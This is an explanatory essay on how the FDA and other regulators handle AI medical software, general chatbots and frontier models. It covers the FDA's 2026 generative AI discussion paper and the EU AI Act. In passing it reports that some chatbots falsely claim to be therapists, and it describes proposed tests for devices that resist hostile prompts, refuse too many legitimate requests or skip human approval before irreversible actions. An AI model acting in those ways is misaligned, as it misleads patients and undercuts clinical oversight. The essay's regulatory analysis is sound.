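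This is a good argument against demanding a randomised trial for every image-measuring tool. It is less convincing as a defence of the current system, because it relies on specialists to catch mistakes and on monitoring to find the ones they miss. Kim cites research suggesting that bad AI advice harms doctors' decisions more than good advice helps them. The MAUDE reports show that the monitoring is poor, and regulators would need to fix it before they could safely do less checking in advance.

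*Michelle M. Mello's Testimony Before the US House Committee* argues that the FDA's powers fall short in some areas and burden developers with outdated rules in others. The evidence fits this middle position better than it fits either side's strongest claims.

### Software that never reaches the FDA

The recall and adverse-event studies cover only products that the FDA has authorised. They leave out the decision-support software that Congress excluded from the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016.

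The FDA interpreted this exclusion narrowly in 2022. According to Sandalow and colleagues, its guidance suggested that a tool might count as a device if doctors used it in an emergency, or if it combined several kinds of data in an opaque algorithm. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, objected in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025) that almost any AI built into an electronic medical record could then need review. He said many developers of these records had deliberately limited their software to avoid regulation. He proposed letting tools that only inform clinicians go on sale without prior review if they met FDA criteria for design and validation. The agency would then check their effects in practice.

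The current guidance, from January 2026, still favours programs whose reasoning a clinician can evaluate. In February 2026, Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* warned that hospitals may hesitate to use decision support if they can't predict which ordinary features will cause it to be regulated as a device.

A wider exclusion spares developers a costly application, but it also removes the product from the FDA's list and from studies that rely on that list, so researchers are less likely to find out if the product gives bad advice. Sandalow and colleagues note that consumers may not realise that the FDA hasn't reviewed the health apps that companies market as wellness products.

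Models that hospitals build only for their own patients are another awkward case, because the FDA's routes to market suit companies with a product to sell. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports a 2026 proposal by Gottlieb that Congress write a specific framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, so that they are neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan.

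Academic centres are a sensible place to try this. They have more staff and data for testing than a small hospital, and a model trained on a centre's own patients doesn't have to work at a new site. Its performance can still drift as those patients and their care change.

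## Would the same rules work for general-purpose AI?

Sorting software by its intended use works badly for general-purpose AI. If regulators counted everything people do with a large language model, its riskiest uses would put it in category IV, even if most people used it to draft emails. If they counted only the uses its maker claims, a model with no claimed medical purpose would fall outside the rules.

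### A chatbot that gives health advice

Suppose a man with chest pain asks a general chatbot whether he should go to hospital. If the maker sold the chatbot for this purpose, it would be guiding care in a critical condition with no professional involved. It would fall in at least category III of the 2014 risk table, and in category IV if users act on the answer immediately. If the maker claims no medical purpose, the chatbot has no category, even though its answer and the risk to the man are the same.

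In practice, whether a general-purpose chatbot is regulated as a medical device depends on what its maker claims. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it reported that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness, but said the product was not intended to diagnose or treat. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots do not fall under the FDA's oversight. It quoted William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University, who told FDA advisers in 2025 that nearly a quarter of language-model users in one study had used a model for mental health. He added that some chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. The IMDRF's definition of intended use relies on information from the maker, and it is unclear whether that includes claims the software generates in conversation.

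Regulators could instead base the rules on actual use, but covering every tool people use this way would be unworkable, because people also look up symptoms on search engines and calculate doses in spreadsheets. A narrower rule might cover only uses that the maker knows are common and has built features for. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not companies market them for health.

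Generative AI companies design products to stay outside the rules, as some makers of earlier medical software did. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, said most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around" the regulated area, for example by handling administrative work.

### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). The paper proposes no policy. Its web page says it is neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years.

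The FDA is looking for new methods because generative AI is hard to test in the usual way. Makers normally test software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency thinks these devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for that.

The paper begins with a grid for assessing risk. One axis covers what the software does, from giving information without directing anyone, such as a heart risk score, to directing action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and finally acting alone. The other axis covers the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

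Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Advice to treat poison ivy with hydrocortisone is low on the grid, while advice on adjusting insulin is high, although the software only produces text in both cases. Among software that acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

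Unlike the 2014 table, this grid accounts for how independently the software acts, and it depends less on the maker's wording. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA suggests that more specific or personal outputs can be more directive, even if they avoid words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. The agency would also consider where a conversation is likely to lead, since a chat can start with general information and end with instructions.

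This would narrow the gap between what a maker claims and what its product does, but only for products that are already devices. Covington points out that the grid doesn't determine whether a function is a device, or how its regions correspond to the three device classes. It wouldn't help the man with chest pain if his chatbot is outside the FDA's authority.

### Testing software like a doctor

Medical schools and licensing boards cannot test a doctor on every possible patient, so they examine a sample of knowledge and skills and then supervise the doctor in practice. The FDA is considering something similar for generative AI devices. The maker would first run the device through standard tests, or benchmarks, and then check how it performs in realistic clinical conditions.

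The benchmarks would cover safety, clinical skill and whether performance holds up across different patients and conditions. Devices that carry out tasks in several steps would face extra tests, such as whether they stop for human approval before doing something irreversible. One safety test would check whether a device keeps to its intended task when users try hostile prompts or emotional appeals, or when conversations are long. A device that refused too many legitimate requests would also fail. This test matters for the intended-use problem because passing it would give a maker some evidence that its general model had become a product with a definite purpose.

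For clinical confirmation, Innolitics lists five methods in rising order of rigour:

- running the device on past patients' data
- running it alongside real care while hiding its output from the clinicians
- testing it with actors who play patients
- having clinicians judge its handling of real cases
- carrying out a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial

Not every device would need the last of these. The law firm WSGR notes that the FDA would test the finished device, because prompts, safeguards and the user interface can change how the underlying model performs.

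The comparison with doctors has limits. An exam works partly because a person who can answer hard medical questions can usually answer easy ones too. Language models' abilities are less even, so a high score is weaker evidence that they can answer questions that weren't on the test. The FDA also warns that public benchmarks may have leaked into a model's training data. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation to be essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. She finds a more basic gap in the FDA's discussion, which does not cover how makers should set the design requirements from which the pass marks would come.

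The FDA has little experience with generative AI to build on. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any device that uses it. But Innolitics describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as having a language-model function. The two sources may differ on what counts as a generative AI device, since Innolitics also says that UpDoc's conversation with the patient runs on top of a fixed protocol.

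### Less proof before sale, more checks afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should sometimes accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker monitors the device more closely afterwards. The maker might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, or watch for drift.

Innolitics, which helps companies get devices cleared, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a model at one time, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Lenz doubts that the FDA would do it. The agency has offered a similar trade for other devices, but in her experience it has been reluctant to follow through, and the monitoring might require new legal powers. The thin adverse-event reports on existing AI devices are another reason for caution.

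The FDA is already testing the idea on a small scale in its TEMPO pilot, in which companies can collect real-world data on digital health products without first obtaining authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent.

Monitoring is harder when a device runs on another company's foundation model. The device maker may not know how the developer trained the model, and an update can change the device's behaviour without the maker doing anything. Hall Render adds that such changes may be difficult to specify in advance, which makes them hard to include in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

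The FDA suggests a voluntary master file, in which the foundation-model developer would confidentially describe the model's architecture, training data, known failures, safeguards and update policy to the agency. With permission, a device maker could then refer to the file without seeing it. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to a manufacturer of gel capsules that tells the FDA its recipe but keeps it from the drug company. Having a file would not mean the model was approved for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective. The scheme's weakness is that it is voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that model developers have little incentive to disclose.

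### What the comments dispute

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reported more than 500 comments, which gave competing advice on how to regulate the technology.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports using the grid's two axes to decide what evidence a maker needs, but doesn't want them to become de facto device classes. It worries that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around them. The FDA had also suggested that a tool might be riskier if patients use it, because they are less able to check an answer. The Chamber rejects any such presumption. It has a point about tools that only prepare questions for a later appointment, but the FDA's concern is reasonable when patients act on the answer alone.

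The Chamber also objects to testing for general "competency", a term it thinks implies human-like ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks. Such tests would keep regulation close to the existing intended-use approach and be easier to enforce, but they would miss tasks that nobody had listed.

There is also disagreement about who should be responsible for generative AI medical devices. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reported that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be accountable for safety and performance, arguing that the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. RAPS reported that in an earlier discussion of generative AI, some FDA advisers thought responsibility might lie with the health systems that deploy it.

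Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that the device lobby AdvaMed thought the FDA's powers were sufficient to regulate generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

People have suggested an FDA-style regulator for AI in general for about a decade, but they have had different parts of the FDA's work in mind. The lawyer Andrew Tutt drew mainly on drug regulation in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He compared opaque algorithms to complex drugs, which doctors may know are effective before anyone can explain how they work. He proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by risk and keep the most dangerous off the market until their makers showed they were safe and effective.

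The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew more on device regulation in *Safe before sale* (2023). It compared foundation models to Class III devices, the highest-risk class, and recommended approval gates at which developers would have to prove safety. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the US-based AI Now Institute, considered both drugs and devices. It focused less on copying the FDA than on how its control over market access makes companies produce evidence that would not otherwise exist.

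More recent proposals are often narrower. In September 2025 US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a federal testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill set no general pass mark. That month California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but not to seek approval. Within medicine, some writers have proposed licensing AI systems much like clinicians. Innolitics reports that the FDA cites one such proposal, published in 2026 by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel.

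### Objections and replies

Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that approval rules, applied simply, would fit advanced AI badly, partly because it is hard to define the product. A drug trial tests one substance for one condition, but a general model has no single use to test. One reply is to regulate finished products, as the FDA does, so that a tutoring app and a legal assistant get different tests even if they share a model. This leaves out general chatbots, but a regulator could test those for particular dangers, such as help with building weapons, without listing every legitimate use. The EU's AI Act partly takes this approach. It has separate duties for general-purpose models, with extra ones for those that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

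Carpenter and Ezell also point out that the risks can spread from one person to another. A patient usually bears the risk of a bad device, but a chatbot that helps a fraudster harms people who never used it. The FDA already weighs such harms when it reviews new tobacco products, because the law requires it to consider the whole population, including people who don't smoke. But those reviews can draw on decades of research into smoking, and nobody has comparable evidence on how a new model will affect fraud or elections, for example.

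Benefit is even harder to assess. Regulators can accept a cancer drug with serious side effects if it extends life, but they have no agreed measure of benefit for a model that writes code, poems and sales letters. A regulator could set only a safety threshold and let buyers judge the benefits, but it would then have no principled way to decide how much risk to accept. It could also require evidence for specific claims, such as that a hiring tool picks better employees. This seems workable for specialised products, but less so for a general assistant.

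The split between developer and deployer is easier to address. A bank that builds a loan adviser on someone else's model can't inspect the training data, and the model's developer can't foresee how the bank will use it. The FDA addresses this with the voluntary master file, while the EU requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them. Under the AI Act, a company that adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's legal duties, so it has a reason to demand good information before it buys.

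Approval also takes time, and if a product is useful, people miss out on its benefits during the delay. Supporters reply that a regulator could review only the most powerful models and approve routine updates in advance. Another danger is capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted mandatory industry fees to give the regulator enough money to be independent. The FDA already charges such fees, and its critics argue that they make it too attentive to the companies that pay. Large AI developers could also afford an approval process that would exclude smaller rivals. Publishing the evidence behind each decision would help outsiders detect favouritism, but it wouldn't make the process cheaper.

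### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

Europe has already copied one part of the medical approach into general AI law. Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (a check that it meets the Act's requirements) after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment "shall not constitute a substantial modification". The Act's general definition of the term also excludes changes the provider planned for in that assessment.

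A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could therefore describe its future retraining in the technical documentation and avoid a fresh assessment each time. Such a description closely resembles a PCCP, but in the US an FDA reviewer has to authorise a PCCP. The EU lets providers carry out the assessment themselves for most high-risk uses outside regulated products, including recruitment and credit scoring, so no independent reviewer has to decide whether the planned changes are too broad or the tests too weak.

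There is no record yet of how well this works. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment to the Act had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts.

### Early access in the United States

The US has moved towards checking the most capable models before release, but it has not passed a licensing law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that could give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

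In October 2026 Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system. On 12 June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After seeing a competitor lose its best products for more than two weeks, a developer may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

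This framework avoids the intended-use problem because it selects models by their capability rather than by the maker's stated purpose. But it lacks much of what makes device regulation predictable. A company applying for 510(k) clearance can read the legal test, the FDA's guidance, and summaries of earlier decisions. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell what officials test for or what would lead them to block a model.
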